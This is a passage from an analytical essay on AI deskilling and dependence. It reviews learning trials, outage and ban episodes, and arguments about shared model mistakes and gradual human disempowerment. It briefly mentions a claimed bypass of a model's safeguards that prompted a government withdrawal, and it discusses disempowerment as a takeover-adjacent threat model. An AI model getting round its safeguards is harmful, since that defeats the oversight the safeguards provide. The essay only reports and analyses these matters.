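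Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets a chatbot that gives hints. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) identifies six experiments, including the Turkish one, that steered learners towards a particular way of using the same AI. In four of them, steering people towards doing more of the work themselves raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, a guided tutor did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam scores. How people use AI therefore seems to affect learning, but telling them to use it well may not be enough.

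### Supervised mathematics tests

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied how students behave outside experiments by looking for changes in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and adjusting a graph on the screen, which are harder to give to a chatbot. This is a quasi-experiment, meaning that the researchers used an existing difference instead of assigning anyone to use AI.

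In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31 per cent among high-school students and 9 per cent among middle-school students, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. On college placement tests, time spent on word problems fell only when students were unsupervised.

The evidence on learning comes from 6,698 answers to randomly chosen questions on supervised placement tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a student who gets 80 per cent right has odds of four to one. Cutting those odds by a quarter leaves three to one, or 75 per cent right. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes this result as a fall from about 80 to 60 per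 cent, but that would cut the odds by more than 60 per cent. On unsupervised tests, where students could use AI, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85 per cent.

It is hard to think of anything other than AI that would improve students' answers to word problems when they are alone and worsen them when someone is watching. The size of the loss is much less certain, with a confidence interval running from a 2 per cent to a 44 per cent fall in the odds. The researchers could not see who used AI, and the data on study time and test results come from different students. Four of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.

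The loss could also have occurred without AI weakening anyone's thinking. Students usually take their first placement test unsupervised, and ALEKS uses their answers to judge what they already know. A student who gets those answers from a chatbot may receive credit for a topic they never understood, and so never practise it. Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge this danger.

### Call-centre workers during outages

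The best-known evidence on the other side is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,179 customer-support agents as their company gradually gave them an AI system that suggested replies to customers. Agents with the system resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour on average. New and less skilled workers gained most, and experienced ones hardly gained at all.

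When the system went down unexpectedly, agents still worked faster than they had before they first got it. These gains were largest among agents who had used it for longer and followed its suggestions more closely, who should have struggled most if relying on the AI had prevented them from learning. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* also reports that workers who lost the system continued to outperform those who had never used it, and interprets this as a sign that it had not deskilled them.

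How the system worked may explain the difference from the Turkish school. It had learnt from the conversations of the company's best agents, and it made suggestions to agents, who still had to deal with the customer themselves. Each call was therefore a worked example, and because similar problems recurred, agents had many chances to remember a good answer. The plain chatbot gave students answers to problems they would not see again in the same form.

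The outages were unplanned, so they are a fairly realistic test. They are weaker evidence about a long interruption, or about new kinds of problems for which the agents had never seen a suggestion. A product may also change after the AI disappears, which would gradually make the remembered answers out of date.

### Trials in which learners kept the benefit

Several trials from 2026 have found that students learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half could use ChatGPT, which had not been instructed to act as a tutor. On a test without AI straight afterwards, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The essays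 they wrote without AI were also somewhat better.

Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate accounts for about a fifth of the immediate gain. Nobody broke the rules a week later.

They also pooled 14 other experiments that tested people without AI after they had learnt with it. On average, learning with AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class of 100 past seven or eight classmates. Many of these experiments used tutors designed for teaching, so the average does not describe what happens when a teenager uses a chatbot at home. But it shows that the Turkish result does not hold for every use of AI in teaching.

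Study time may explain much of the disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes's study, both groups spent nearly all of the 35 minutes on the task, but the group with AI spent less time writing and more time reading. At home, students can use AI to finish early, as the ALEKS records suggest they do. If learning were proportional to time, a student who cut study time by 27 per cent would have to learn 37 per cent more per minute to learn the same amount (1 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 1.37). Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues of Chinese secondary students that fits this explanation. The AI users who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the fall in exam scores, while those who took as long as students without AI scored just as well as them.

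In the largest trial, university teachers designed the AI tools themselves. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, recruited 55 classes with 7,200 students, mostly in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. They randomly chose which classes would get their teacher's AI tools immediately and which would wait a term. The teachers built practice tutors, coaches that answered questions with more questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. Most required students to attempt a problem before seeing an answer.

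Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.26 or 0.32 standard deviations more in the AI classes than in the others, depending on whether the analysis counted classes or students. Two researchers from the Turkish trial, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, also worked on this study.

This is strong evidence that AI can help when teachers build it into a course, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because both confidence intervals almost reach zero. After the trial began, the researchers decided to exclude ten classes whose exams had allowed AI. That was sensible, but a rule set in advance would have been more convincing. Students in the waiting classes could use ordinary chatbots on their own, so the trial compares planned use of AI with unplanned use. It doesn't show whether students would have learnt as much without any AI.

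Evidence from law is mixed but mostly encouraging. Midwest Frontier AI describes a trial with about 100 law students, some of whom used AI from the start of an assignment while the rest used it only to edit the final draft. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that the students who used AI from the start did better later, even without it. Contractor and Reyes report that using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of juniors. Perhaps senior lawyers can recognize and remember what is good about a draft, while juniors have less to compare it with. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the people who most need to build a skill would be the least likely to build it by using AI.

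### Guided tutors as a remedy

Across these studies, learners usually do best when the AI leaves them some of the work. A guided tutor does this by default, so students do not have to resist asking for the answer each time. It can be as good as a human tutor, at least for a short course. In *StudentBench* (2026), people preparing for the GRE, an American test for admission to postgraduate study, learnt as much from AI tutors as from human ones. However, the study had no group that worked through the problems alone, and in the study in Turkey such a group did as well as the students with an AI tutor.

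*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI tutor with ordinary revision for school science exams in England and found that students who used the tutor did better on written answers in the short term. Some students dropped out before the end, and Medly, the company that makes the tutor, paid for the evaluation. The report presents the result as provisional and recommends repeating the study.

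An AI tutor also has to withhold answers reliably. One teacher in Li and colleagues' trial rewrote the instructions several times, and the AI still gave away answers to discussion questions. Another found that a few students used the tools a lot and the rest only once. A student who gets a hint from the school's tutor can also ask an ordinary chatbot for the solution. Liu and colleagues think such tutors would help only marginally, because AI companies build their general products to answer at once, whereas a good mentor would sometimes decline. That may be too pessimistic, given that the students in Li and colleagues' trial learnt more even though ordinary chatbots were freely available. But those students faced supervised exams, which gave them a reason to learn.

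### Later tests and relearning

None of these trials tested the same people unaided after several months or years. Contractor and Reyes waited a week. Li and colleagues measured whole terms but saw few classes a second time. The ALEKS records cover almost three years after ChatGPT's release, but the analysis does not follow individual students from practice to test. A gap that appears after an hour might close as everyone forgets, or widen because a pupil who never quite learnt fractions will find algebra harder the next year.

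None of these studies has measured how quickly people can make up the loss, which matters more in an emergency than their score when they first lose AI. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study had written Python for years, and those who scored 50 per cent could probably have learnt Trio from its manual in an afternoon or two. A pupil with the same score in basic arithmetic might need a teacher for months. Both would be recorded as doing worse without AI, but only the pupil's loss would be hard to repair during a long outage.

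Researchers could measure how much extra teaching people need after learning with AI by adding one stage to the trials they already run. After the unaided test, they would give both groups the same lessons without AI and count the hours until each person reached a set standard. If people who had learnt with AI needed ten hours and the others needed nine, a school or employer could plan for the extra hour. A third group could learn with a human helper who gave answers just as freely. Anthropic lists the comparison between AI and human help among the questions its trial left open. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the harm comes from AI and how much from getting the answer too easily.

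## AI services that stopped or were withdrawn

People have lost access to AI in the middle of their work because of a regulator, a government order and several technical faults, and not only in trials where researchers decide when to withdraw it. Such interruptions can slow people down, reveal that they have lost a skill, or leave the public without a service it needs.

Slower work is the least serious of these results. It is also weak evidence of lost skill unless people become slower than they were before they had the tool, and the call-centre agents did not become slower than that.

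### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot over privacy concerns. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after responding to those concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the first four working days of Italy's ban. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and collaborate on code, and compared Italians with people in Austria, France and Spain. Output rose among less experienced Italians, defined as those with newer accounts. About 23 per cent of them produced something on an average day, and the ban raised that share by about two percentage points. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, although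 they closed slightly fewer issues (reported bugs and requests).

Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been misleading beginners. They cite a study by Samia Kabir and colleagues in which 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and readers overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. A beginner could spend hours on a mistake that an expert would spot. They also consider the simpler explanation that the chatbot was a distraction.

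Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite. They studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over the full four weeks and estimated that the ban cut Italians' output by 6.4 per cent. The average Italian in their data made about six contributions a week, so the loss was about one and a half contributions per person over the whole ban. Output fell by 15.2 per cent among the newest quarter of users, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Italians also took up fewer new programming languages, though the evidence for that is weaker.

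Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's short window, but that cannot fully explain it. Their own estimate for the first week of the ban, which includes the same four working days, is a fall of about 8 per cent. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and separated beginners from experts differently. An effect that changes direction with such choices is probably small, and the evidence from the ban is inconclusive on whether losing ChatGPT slowed programmers down. Neither study can show whether programmers had lost skill, because both compared the ban with the weeks just before it, when the programmers already had ChatGPT.

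Many Italians immediately looked for ways round the ban. The simplest was a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google's measure of interest in VPNs rose by 52 points on the first working day and was 21 points higher on average over that week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9 per cent. Both studies may therefore underestimate the effect of losing ChatGPT completely, because a VPN helps only while the service is still running somewhere else.

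Programmers in 2023 mostly asked ChatGPT questions and copied its answers. Many now use agents that write and submit whole changes to a project, so the Italian results are a poor guide to the effects of a similar ban today.

### Four working days without chatbots

GitHub records show how much people produced, but not how they coped. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked eleven heavy users in South Korea to give up chatbots for four working days, and analysed data from the ten who kept to the rules. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. All ten wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a chatbot, 200 entries in all, and gave an interview afterwards.

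The participants put off some tasks, gave up on others, and lowered their standards. One student, who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor, decided that her English did not have to be perfect. Several had forgotten how long tasks took. The English teacher needed so much more time to find materials that she had to rearrange her schedule or work late.

They were reluctant to ask other people for help. One feared being called a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions he could easily look up. Another usually got a second opinion by switching from ChatGPT to a rival chatbot, Grok. Yet two of those who did ask people found them more helpful than a chatbot. Colleagues can be a fallback only if people are willing to ask them, and this group had become less used to asking.

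Participants said they understood their work better when they worked alone because they had to follow the reasoning themselves, and several felt the result was more their own.

Oh and colleagues argue that these gaps in people's work are signs of adaptation to a tool and should not count as evidence of lost skill. That is a reasonable reading of the delays, because the participants knew they would have their chatbots back in four days and so it made sense to postpone tedious jobs. If the chatbots had failed with no end date, they would have had to start sooner.

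The participants were less sure that their skills were intact. All ten said that using chatbots had held back their skills, and the junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Another participant had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. If she is right, this is a case of never-skilling. But nobody tested the skills of any of the ten, and the researchers had chosen them because they relied heavily on chatbots. The study shows that their work was slower and sometimes poorer, but not how much of this was due to missing skill.

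### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what foreigners may obtain, for national security reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

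The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. According to the Free Press Journal, a group of American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, while customers who used the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms had to wait beyond 1 July.

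Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so users could switch to them. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the order. In those days they used it for 82 per cent of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). During the suspension, three-quarters of their pull requests named Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that had scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test.

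The move did very little harm to their work on Hua's measures. Hua compared them with 8,908 programmers who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. With Fable 5, the share of pull requests that became part of a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). The programmers did not slow down either. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day each before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

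These measures would miss many kinds of harm. About 93 per cent of the group's pull requests already succeeded before Fable 5 came out, so a better model had little room to improve the rate. In a sample that Hua checked, programmers had approved 95 per cent of the successful changes themselves. A change therefore counted as a success if its author was satisfied with it, whatever its quality. Harder tasks might also have suffered, but Hua suspects that programmers mostly give AI work that the older model could already do.

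In the two weeks after Fable 5 returned, fewer than three in ten of the group's pull requests included its name. This might mean the group hardly missed it, but price probably contributed, since from 8 July subscribers had to pay for it separately.

Three days is too short for people to forget how to program, so the episode provides no evidence about skill loss. Programmers switched from the best model to the second best, in the same tool and from the same company. The result is reassuring about that kind of downgrade but provides almost no evidence about the effects of losing AI altogether.

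The withdrawal of Fable 5 also showed that a supplier's good will guarantees little. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep selling the model, but still had to withdraw it from customers around the world within hours. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

### Three services failing on one morning

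On 3 September 2026, Claude (Anthropic's chatbot), Grok and ChatGPT all failed during the same few hours. The companies' notices, as reported by Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Info-Tech Research Group, give this timeline:

| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Trouble ended (UTC) | Cause the company gave |
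|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 13:23 | by 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:07 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 14:43 | fix at 15:17, declared over at 16:55 | A routing error |

All three were disrupted at the same time for at least 34 minutes, from 14:43 until OpenAI applied its fix, though some requests still got through. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm a fault.

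Nobody has confirmed a shared cause. The best clue is an apology from SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, to its "compute partners", the firms that rent its computers. ITPro reports that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, so a fault there could have affected Claude as well as Grok. But Anthropic did not name any outside supplier, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that SpaceXAI did not say what had gone wrong. OpenAI's routing error has no known connection with either outage.

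Coincidence is also possible, because these services fail fairly often. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* puts their downtime over 90 days at about 8 and 13 hours, based on the companies' own uptime figures of 99.64 per cent for ChatGPT and 99.4 per cent for Claude's website. If their faults were independent, both would be down together for about three minutes in 90 days (0.0036 × 0.006 × 2,160 hours). The overlap on 3 September lasted at least eleven times as long. However, one half-hour overlap every three years would give the same three-minute average, so this one overlap cannot show that the services share a weakness. Grok's failure at the same time makes coincidence less likely, unless Grok and Claude failed for the same reason.

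### Why a rival may not be a fallback

A customer who pays for two AI services expects one to work when the other fails. Duke University's staff and students use both Claude and OpenAI's models. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), the notice its technicians posted that day, recorded trouble with both. CircleID points out that, for such a customer, separate faults at the same time have much the same effect as one shared fault.

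Competing AI services may depend on the same equipment. Anthropic also relies on infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to ITPro, and two of those companies sell competing models. AI services also depend on other companies to reach their users. Oh and colleagues mention that a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services.

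Even a rival with separate equipment may not have room for all the users of a service that fails. Suppose three services have 100 million users each, and each can handle 130 million. If one fails and its users divide evenly between the other two, each will have 150 million and may fail in turn. Some people on social media suggested that ChatGPT had failed this way on 3 September, after users of Grok and Claude moved to it. OpenAI's explanation does not support that suggestion, but such a failure could happen wherever a service's spare capacity is smaller than the number of people likely to switch to it.

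A legal order can also affect several suppliers. Anthropic argued in June that every company's models had the kind of weakness found in Fable 5, and that applying the same standard to all of them would stop nearly all new releases. Customers could then have kept their older models but could not have replaced Fable 5 with a competitor's new model.

### The cost of changing supplier

Hua's programmers could switch models within a day because both models came from Anthropic and ran in the same tool. A company that has adapted a model to its own records, tested it and built it into its products would have to repeat much of that work to switch to another.

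Two committees of the US House of Representatives warned in a report that if Chinese open-weight models become established in American companies, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions (summarised in Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make them work, so anyone can download and run a copy.

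The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner base that warning on telephone network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set up a 5-billion-dollar programme to replace. In the report's foreword, the committees' chairmen say only that replacing AI models "can take months of work". Both estimates may be right if one company needs months and the whole country years. Companies can rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, so the government would first have to find all the copies. But nobody has carried out such a removal, and the chairmen were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models and support for American ones.

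Downloaded models are also useful as a fallback. A company that runs one on its own computers could have kept working through the failures of 3 September, and no supplier could switch off its copy as Anthropic switched off Fable 5. The company would have less protection against changes in the terms or availability of later versions. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

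The foreword also describes how AI has entered services that people need. For example, a pharmacy may use an AI model to text customers when their prescriptions are ready. If that model fails, the medicine is still on the shelf and the customer can telephone. The accounts of the Italian ban, the June withdrawal and the September failures describe disrupted work, but none reports that an essential service stopped. An AI failure would disrupt a pharmacy more if AI also ordered its stock and checked its doses, and the pharmacy no longer had enough staff who could do those jobs.

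## Whether dependence on AI differs in kind from dependence on people

The same four questions apply to a pharmacy that loses its AI and to a country that loses its grain imports. For the seven cases, the answers look like this:

| Case | Who else has the skill? | Can supply fail for everyone at once? | How long to relearn or replace, and how long can people wait? | Does the supplier need its users or answer to them? |
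|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Farmers at home and abroad | Yes, in a blockade or long power cut | Months to a harvest; days or weeks of food at home | Yes, through sales |
| Manufactured goods | Usually other firms; for Fogbank, almost nobody | Rarely, unless there is a single maker | Two years for Fogbank; the old warheads stayed in service | Yes, through sales and contracts |
| Tools in small societies | Nobody within reach | Yes, if an epidemic kills the makers | Decades for the Inughuit, who survived without kayaks | Yes, as neighbours |
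| Pilots and navigators | The few crews who practise older methods | Yes, within range of a jammer | Days or weeks of practice; minutes in the air | Partly; states run the satellites |
| Accountants and endoscopists | The program's maker; doctors elsewhere | Only if many workplaces share a system | Two years for the accountants, whose books could wait | Yes, through contracts |
| Learners with AI | Teachers and older colleagues | Yes, if they share a chatbot | Unknown; seldom urgent | Yes, through fees |
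| AI services that stopped | Many of the users; rival models | Yes, as three services showed | Hours to weeks; most work could wait | Yes, but a government can overrule it |

Food is the most dangerous dependence in the table, because people run out of it long before anyone can grow more. The AI cases are milder, because most of the interrupted work could wait and many people could still do it without AI. The evidence so far does not show that depending on AI differs in kind from depending on people. If it does differ, the reason must lie in what happens as AI takes over more work.

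One workable test for a difference in kind is to take a case of dependence on people and increase only its extent, for example by reducing the number of suppliers or handing over more skills. If the contrast with AI remains however far the dependence is increased, the difference is one of kind; otherwise it is one of degree. Differences of degree can still be the more dangerous ones, since even a three-month power cut differs from a three-hour one only in degree.

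### Living by other people's skills

The case against any difference in kind starts with Adam Smith's argument that people get their dinner from the butcher, brewer and baker by appealing to the tradesmen's self-interest, not their kindness. The customer doesn't need to know how to slaughter a pig, or even like the butcher, because each has something the other wants. On this view, depending on an AI company is no different, because it sells people a service they could not easily provide for themselves and loses money if they stop buying.

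People also rely on others for most of what they know. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig listed some of his own beliefs, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor, and said he had no evidence for them. But he had good reason to think that someone else did, and he argued that this can make a belief rational even if the believer could never gather or understand the evidence.

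He also argued that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. A patient who reads a little about the heart and then overrules a cardiologist will usually do worse than one who defers. The patient can check up on the cardiologist, but mainly by asking other doctors, which means relying on them too.

Experts rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps 50 more, and one group spent about 60 analysing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number, and none could have revised the theory if the results called for it. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the group and to none of its members. A doctor who accepts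 a finding from an AI would then be doing what scientists routinely do when they accept a colleague's results.

People have also given up skills many times before. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* lists the archers put out of work by gunpowder and the scribes replaced by printing. The economist David Autor (2024) adds typesetters, fur trappers and farriers, who shoe horses, and notes that new kinds of expert, such as oncologists and software engineers, appeared as technology and society changed. In *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that some lost skills were drudgery and that people who stop using one ability often develop another. But he does worry about some losses, especially of capacities such as judgement and imagination, which people need whatever their work is.

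This history shows that a society can lose a skill without much harm. It is weaker evidence that a society can lose many skills at once without much harm, because the people who gave up one skill usually kept related ones. When hand typesetting died out, for example, editors could still spot mistakes on a page.

### Many skills at once, including checking

People who rely on calculators may get worse at arithmetic, but they still decide what to calculate. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) accept that losing such a skill may matter little, because calculators are very reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. Relying on language models, the systems behind chatbots, could weaken reasoning, writing and judgement together. Ibrahim and colleagues call this broad deskilling and find it more worrying,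 because the models are not yet reliable across all these areas and because people whose reasoning has weakened will also be worse at judging information, including the models' answers.

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) draws the boundary in much the same place. It accepts pocket calculators and robot vacuum cleaners but objects to asking a language model whom to date or having one write a student's first academic essay. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI can increasingly both do a calculation and work out which one a problem requires.

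Hardwig argued that a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence, which helps to explain why losing the ability to check would matter. A patient trusts a family doctor, who trusts a cardiologist, who has examined the heart. Hardwig also thought that bias does less damage among experts than between an expert and a layperson, because experts can test one another's arguments. If the cardiologist and all the colleagues who might object take their answers from the same model, no person at the end of the chain has weighed the evidence.

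For that to happen, every cardiologist would have to stop looking. People can also check some answers without the skill that produced them. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051, although finding those factors takes longer. Advice on whether to study law is much harder to check, because the results take years to appear and nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out.

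There is also little evidence yet of broad deskilling. In the trials with students and programmers, some did worse at the kind of task they had practised with AI, such as fractions, but that does not show that their general judgement suffered.

The breadth of dependence on AI is, on its own, a difference of degree. A rich man with a secretary, a lawyer, an accountant and a tutor for his children also relies on others for many skills, including a good deal of judgement. His staff still have those skills even if he ends up helpless.

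### Better systems and shared mistakes

Much of the case against relying on AI is that it makes mistakes, and this objection weakens as the systems improve. Few people worry that calculators have left them unable to do long division. If a model became right more often than the experts who might check it, Hardwig's reasoning implies that people should usually defer to it. Losing the ability to dispute its answers would then do them little harm on an ordinary day.

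Better AI systems reduce the average number of errors, but they do less to remove the danger that everyone fails at once. Suppose 1,000 doctors each see a patient with the same rare condition, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of misdiagnosing it. About 50 will get it wrong, and there is practically no chance that half of them will. If they all instead follow one model that misdiagnoses 1 per cent of rare conditions, an average of only 10 doctors will be wrong per condition. But because the model gives every doctor the same answer, all 1,000 will be wrong about one condition in every 100.

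A model ten times better would lower the average to one mistaken doctor in 1,000, because the conditions it misdiagnoses would be rarer. But all 1,000 doctors would still be wrong when one of those conditions appeared, and by then fewer of them might be able to recognize the mistake.

Human experts also make the same mistakes as one another, because they share textbooks and learn from their colleagues. For decades, many doctors advised parents to lay babies on their fronts to sleep, which raised the risk of cot death. The risk of shared mistakes therefore differs in degree between AI and people, although one model that answers everybody can spread a mistake further than any textbook.

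Ibrahim and colleagues warn that organisations in healthcare, infrastructure and public safety may buy the same AI systems, so one flaw could disrupt them all. GPS already creates a similar weakness for aircraft and ships. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that shopping lists and photo albums can be part of a person's mind, and he does not consider this good or bad in itself. But according to New Scientist, he worries that people who extend their minds with online AI will be vulnerable if a power cut or cyber-attack makes it unavailable.

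Running models locally only partly solves the problem, because copies of one model share its mistakes. If a thousand hospitals each ran a copy, they would be less vulnerable to an outage, but they could all still get the same wrong answer. To protect themselves from both, they would need different models on separate machines, and some staff whose habits of thought did not come from any of those models. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments by Ashkinaze and others in which people who had written with a language model produced less varied ideas, even when they later worked without it.

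### Skills that no person practises

A patient who leaves an operation to a surgeon does not learn to operate, but the surgeon and any trainees who assist get more practice. If a machine does the whole operation, nobody gets that practice.

This difference meets the test for a difference in kind. A society that relies on human specialists retains their skills as a by-product of using their services. Even a country that depends completely on a few surgeons still has people who know how to operate. If machines do the work instead, the society has to make a deliberate effort to retain the skill.

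A country might not need to train many people to preserve a trade. Keeping 500 practitioners when careers last 40 years requires training 12 or 13 people a year (500 ÷ 40 = 12.5). But all 500 also need enough work to stay good at it, and somebody has to pay them for work that a machine would do more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues expect investment in human skills to fall instead. Once people think machines will take over a task, they have less reason to spend years learning it, and employers have less reason to teach it, even if the machines are not ready yet.

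The engineers do not gain the skill either. People who build a system that finds growths in the bowel usually cannot do a colonoscopy, and they may be unable to explain step by step how the system recognises a growth.

Earlier machines, such as the pin machine and the navigation computer, also took over work that people had done, so the difference is between dependence on people and on machines in general. AI extends this difference to work such as diagnosis and legal drafting, for which societies have always had to keep trained people.

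AI may also preserve skills better than earlier machines could. A language model can explain a procedure and set exercises, whereas a pin machine cannot teach anyone to make pins. Kulveit and colleagues, despite their fears about AI, accept that it can provide mentoring and teaching on a scale that human teachers cannot. In some trials, students learnt more with AI, which supports this view. Anyone can also copy a downloaded model, so the knowledge in it need not be lost when one expert dies. The Inughuit waited decades for visitors who could build a kayak. A model could have described the frame to them in minutes, but it could not have taught them how the wood should feel as it bends.

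That last gap is serious, and a model may also lack details that nobody recorded, such as the impurity in Fogbank. The model is also no help in a power cut unless someone has kept a copy, a computer and a way to run it. Most people will not spend years learning a trade they never expect to work in, even from the best teacher.

### Mentors who decline to help

Liu and colleagues contrasted chatbots with mentors, who sometimes hold back an answer because the learner will need the skill later. A mentor may also remember what the learner could do last month, and so can tell useful effort from floundering.

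Most of the people we rely on are not mentors, though. A plumber fixes the pipe without making the householder try first, which is what most customers want. People provide both teaching and service, and software can too. It can be designed to withhold help, as the guided tutors in the trials were.

Mentors and AI companies have different incentives. A senior programmer who trains a junior gains a colleague who can share on-call shifts, while a company that charges a monthly fee earns nothing extra when a customer learns to manage without it. A plumber doesn't either, but nobody has a plumber on hand for every small task. Human helpers are also sometimes unavailable, which forces learners to try some things alone. Schools and employers could recreate both conditions by paying for AI tutors that sometimes withhold help and judging those tutors by what learners can do unaided.

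### Suppliers that need their customers

Smith's baker provides bread because the customer can pay, and most customers earned the money by doing work that other people needed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need for human work has kept economies and governments roughly in line with what people want, and that AI could remove that need. They call the result *gradual disempowerment*, the loss of human influence over institutions as those institutions stop needing human work.

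They point out that American consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the economy, and that workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. The economy is thus mostly people making things for other people. People influence it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also have influence because they are needed. A government needs workers to tax and soldiers to fight, and even a dictator needs human police.

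If AI can do work more cheaply than people, competition pushes firms and governments to use it, because those that hold back lose to their rivals. Wages then shrink, households have less to spend, and a strike no longer hurts the employer. People might vote to protect their incomes, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on influencing laws and public opinion.

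None of this requires an AI to rebel or disobey. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the danger is even greater than the paper suggests, and he emphasizes the role of force more. Governments have had to treat people tolerably because they needed people's labor and because people could rebel. Mowshowitz expects both restraints to fade.

The loss of mutual need also passes the test for a difference in kind. A town's only baker can charge more than ten competing bakers could, but still needs other people's work. Smith knew that need could be very unequal. He observed that in a wage dispute, an employer could live on savings for a year or two, while many workers could not last a week. But he thought that in the long run the employer might need the workers as much as they needed the employer. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which this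 mutual need would no longer exist.

The idea that AI will make companies and governments need people less is a forecast. AI companies still need paying customers, as bakers do, and employers still need staff. The nearest precedent may be states that live on oil, whose rulers need less from their citizens. Some political scientists have found that such states tend to be less democratic, but others dispute the link. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Its example suggests that citizens can keep control of a government that no longer needs most of their taxes, at least where they already had good institutions and the government still needed their work in other ways.

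### Losing power peacefully

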